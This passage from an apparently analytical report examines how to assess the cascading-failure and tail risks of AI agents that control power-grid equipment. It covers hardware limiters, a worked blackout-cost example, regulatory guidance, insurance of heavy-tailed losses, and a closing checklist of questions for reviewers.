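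As with the backup pumps, the protection depends mostly on the limiter failing independently of the agent. If one in ten of the agent's errors also disables the limiter, a bad command gets through a hundred times as often. Design evidence is more useful here than further testing of the agent. A wiring diagram can show that the limiter has its own sensor, and if the limiter follows a few fixed rules, engineers may be able to check every combination of inputs.

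A cap on the total power that a fleet of agents can shift can make the operator's safety case testable. Suppose hardware prevents 500 agents from shifting more than 300 megawatts in total, and the grid can withstand losing 300 megawatts even on an evening when it is already strained. The operator then has to show that the cap works, which engineers can test directly, instead of having to prove that the agents fail together less than once in 190 years, which is impossible.

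### An agent that lowers the average and raises the tail

The right comparison is between the grid with the agent and the grid without it, because the existing grid also fails. In Italy in 2003, operators asked for too small a cut in imports. In Spain in 2025, staff had to switch shunt reactors by hand while voltage climbed, and old relays tripped at the wrong settings. An assessment that compares an agent with faultless people and equipment will reject agents that would have made the grid safer.

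Here is an invented region, with the price of the agent left out. For simplicity, no year has more than one large blackout.

| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outages | $100 million a year | $70 million a year |
| Blackout costing $1 billion | Once in 50 years | Once in 100 years |
| Blackout costing $20 billion | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 500 years |
| Average yearly loss | $140 million | $120 million |
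| Value at risk, worst 1 percent of years | $1.1 billion | $1.07 billion |
| Tail average, worst 1 percent of years | $3.0 billion | $4.9 billion |

The agent handles everyday trouble well, but its shared faults double the frequency of the worst blackout. The average loss falls, and so does the value at risk, because that measure counts only the loss at the threshold of the worst 1 percent of years. Only the tail average, which is the average loss across those worst years, shows the problem. The $20 billion blackout happens in one in ten of them without the agent and two in ten with it.

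Experience is unlikely to show whether the agent should control equipment. Even with the agent in place, there is a 94 percent chance that 30 years will pass without a $20 billion blackout. If none occurs, the agent will save an average of $40 million a year, and everyone concerned will regard it as a success.

The case for accepting the agent is that it saves the region $20 million a year on average, even counting the extra disasters. Ordinary outages also hurt people, every year. A country with 100 such regions would save $2 billion a year on average, and if the regions' disasters were independent, it could spread the cost of a rare disaster in one region over all the others. Refusing the agent is also risky. Stewart and colleagues argue that grids are becoming too complex for people to manage alone. If they are right, disasters will become more frequent than the once in 1,000 years in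 the left column, even without the agent.

One argument for refusing the agent is that the saving depends on the figure of once in 500 years, which nobody can check. If the true figure is once in 333 years, the agent saves nothing on average, and if it is more frequent than that, the agent loses money. The regions' disasters will not be independent if all 100 buy the same agent. A dollar lost in a $20 billion blackout may also do more harm than a dollar lost in an ordinary outage, because hospitals and water supplies fail together and help has to come from further away. If each of those dollars counts double, the two grids are equally good, and if it counts more than double, refusing the agent is better.

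I don't expect people to agree on that weight, but an assessment can at least state it, so that the disagreement is about something definite. Utilities already make this kind of choice when they accept frequent, certain losses to avoid a rare catastrophe. Stewart and colleagues describe how Pacific Gas and Electric and other utilities deliberately cut off customers during droughts with high winds, because a damaged line could start a wildfire.

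Besides approving or rejecting an agent, there is usually a third option, which is to restrict it. Suppose a cap on the fleet gives up half of the agent's everyday benefit but keeps the frequency of the worst blackout at once in 1,000 years. Ordinary outages then cost $85 million a year, and the $1 billion blackout happens once in 75 years. The average loss is $118 million, slightly better than with the unrestricted agent, and the tail average is back to about $3.0 billion. In this example, the restricted agent is the best of the three options. It won't always be, but anyone who proposes an unrestricted agent should have to show the figures for a restricted one.

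### What official documents ask for

Most official advice on AI in infrastructure is voluntary. Stewart and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that there was no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector. They expected standards to lag behind adoption. They also noted that smaller utilities, which face less regulation, had moved quickly to cloud services and probably to AI.

The advice closest to this subject is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and to make sure that every process can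 revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise operators to check whether an established technology would do before choosing AI. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They list a higher risk of cascading failure as a possible effect of unreliable AI, because AI can couple actions more tightly.

The document includes a sample assessment of an imaginary AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The AI counts as successful if downtime falls by 25 percent, maintenance costs fall by 15 percent and overall equipment effectiveness rises by 10 percent. The only risk the assessment lists is that the owner might replace equipment too early. This may be enough for one generator. But all three targets are averages, and an owner who copied the template for a fleet would not have to consider what happens if the same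 AI wrongly takes 20 generators out of service in one week.

The 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom is stricter. It mainly covers language-model agents in IT systems. Under it, organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, this excludes dispatching a large battery, let alone opening a transmission breaker. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies also want humans to keep approving high-impact actions. Yet the guidance notes that agents are already increasingly used across critical infrastructure, so some of its readers have presumably gone further than it recommends.

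North America's reliability standards are binding and address cascading directly. NERC defines cascading as an uncontrolled succession of equipment losses that spreads beyond an area predetermined by studies. Its planning standard, TPL-001, requires planners to simulate a list of equipment failures. If an extreme event on the list leads to cascading, they must evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful, but they need not adopt any. The standards mostly cover equipment at 100 kilovolts and above, so they may not apply to a fleet of home batteries.

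The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating. Providers of such systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, build in logging and human oversight, and make the system suitably accurate and robust. They must also report serious disruptions of critical infrastructure within two days. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for this category. The Act's preamble describes safety components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function. Software that shields a transformer from overload therefore seems to qualify, but software that trades a battery's output may not, even though it could do more damage.

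### Whether anyone asks for a joint assessment

NERC's standard PRC-012-2, which predates AI agents, contains the clearest existing requirement to examine automatic systems together. It covers remedial action schemes, which detect a predetermined condition, such as the loss of two particular lines, and respond automatically, for example by disconnecting a power plant. At least every five years, planners must check that each scheme avoids harmful interactions with other schemes and with protection and control systems. For most schemes, they must also check that accidental operation caused by one faulty component would not lead to cascading failures. Ordinary control software generally falls outside the definition of a remedial action scheme, so most control agents probably would too. Regulators could extend this review to cover them instead of creating a new one.

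The EU AI Act addresses the question one product at a time. A high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. This requirement gives each provider a reason to test its agent alongside others, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for assessing all the agents on one grid.

The 2026 guidance describes the danger well. In one scenario, a small flaw makes a group of agents hand tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some of the agents then produce false outputs, and others accept them. The guidance's closing recommendations include evaluations designed for agents and "system-theoretic approaches" to security, which look for hazards in the interactions between a system's parts. An organisation that followed this advice would have to assess its own agents together. Agents with different owners are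 harder to assess because no owner can inspect the others' agents. Reid and colleagues wrote their 2026 report for that situation, but it offers a framework for analysis and doesn't oblige anyone to act. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published an earlier guide by Reid and colleagues, accepts that testing agents individually misses risks that could seriously affect critical infrastructure.

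None of this requires anyone to estimate how failures spread among all the agents on a grid, or how large the worst losses could be. The grid operator is the natural choice for this work, since only it sees the whole system. It would need the authority to demand settings, logs and software versions from the owners.

HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, an opinion article by a former CIA official, argues for turning the US guidance into mandatory minimum requirements, including human overrides, logs of every autonomous action, and isolation that limits the damage from a compromised agent. It cites a December 2024 finding by the US government's auditors that the Department of Homeland Security's guidance for assessing risks to infrastructure did not fully address both the probability and the potential harm of AI-related attacks. The department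 agreed to fix this. The article's proposals concern attackers, but isolation and logs would help just as much against accidental errors.

### How insurers treat heavy-tailed losses

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains why an owner can't easily pass the risk of rare, extreme losses on to an insurer. Its authors include people from insurers, universities and AI companies. The report discloses that Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains one of the standards the report compares, so its optimism about the future insurance market deserves some caution.

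Insurance depends on losses happening at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 100 fleets, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $50 million loss. It pays $50 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, $200 million is enough to cover the claims in 99.7 percent of years. If one shared fault hits all 100 fleets once in a century, the average is still $50 million, but the insurer needs $5 billion for the year it happens. Customers pay for that idle capital through higher premiums.

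Heavy tails make losses harder to insure, even when the losses are independent. Trout and colleagues note that if one loss can be far larger than all the others, selling more policies can increase an insurer's exposure to catastrophe faster than its premium income. For an uncapped power law, this happens when the exponent is below 1, and several of the exponents measured for blackouts are close to 1.

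Insurers have responded with exclusions and low limits. Dedicated AI policies pay up to about $50 million, which is 0.25 percent of the $20 billion loss in the blackout example. Some insurers exclude losses that begin with a failure at the company that supplied the underlying model, because three suppliers account for over 80 percent of the market. This exclusion is sensible for insurers, but it removes coverage for the *common-cause error* that a fleet owner should worry about most. Cyber policies already have exclusions for failures of critical infrastructure.

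Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that, in March 2026, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI losses sat in older policies that don't mention AI. After a loss, the insurer and the policyholder may disagree about whether such a policy applies and how many events occurred. If 500 batteries fail and each causes $1 million of damage, a policy with a limit of $50 million per event pays a tenth of the total if the failures count as one event, and could pay all of it if they count as 500. After the attacks on the World Trade Center, billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether there had been one event or two. According to the report, it is an open question how a policy should treat a failure that emerges from the interaction of several agents.

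Private insurers could struggle to cover catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars. Trout and colleagues consider losses above about $50 billion nearly uninsurable without government support. They suggest catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and a mutual insurer owned by AI developers as further sources of money.

Insurers can still reduce risk through the conditions they set. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues that premiums should depend heavily on an agent's authority, because the same model poses a modest risk when drafting text under supervision but a much larger one when running industrial controls. Public loss data is scarce, so he recommends using scenarios and maps of which customers depend on which suppliers. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers ask for "chaos testing", in which engineers corrupt one agent's output to see whether the others pass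 on the fault. This resembles the insertion test for λ, so an owner who has already run that test could use the results to negotiate a lower premium.

US nuclear operators set a precedent after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they created an institute to inspect plants and share incident data, together with a mutual insurer that gave discounts for good results. Serious incidents then declined sharply. But those operators knew they would bear large uninsured losses from an accident. A fleet owner whose worst losses fall mostly on the public has a weaker motive to prevent them, so insurance is unlikely to produce the same discipline unless liability rules also change.

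### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who has a day to read an assessment can't repeat the calculations, but can ask:

1. **How many of the error-free decisions came from the worst hours of the year?** If nobody knows, the error rate describes easy conditions.
2. **What do the agents share, and who checked?** If the answer is a supplier's assurance, the assessment may have counted copies of one agent as independent evidence.
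3. **Which empty cells in the coupling table did someone try to disprove?** An untested cell may hide a path that every later calculation treats as impossible.
4. **What is λ on stressed evenings?** A single yearly figure hides the conditions in which large cascades develop.
5. **Do the loss records come from before the agents arrived?** If so, the estimated tail describes a different grid.
6. **What is the tail average with the agent, without it, and with a restricted version?** An assessment that gives only the average or the value at risk could have approved the agent in the example without noticing the danger.
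7. **Who pays in the worst case?** If the figures stop at the owner's own losses or the insurance limit, they leave out most of the harm.
8. **Would one false reading mislead both the agent and the device that is supposed to stop it?** If it would, the assessment has counted the same protection twice.
9. **Which result would make the owner withdraw the agent, and who could order it?** Without an answer, the approval is permanent, whatever the monitoring finds.
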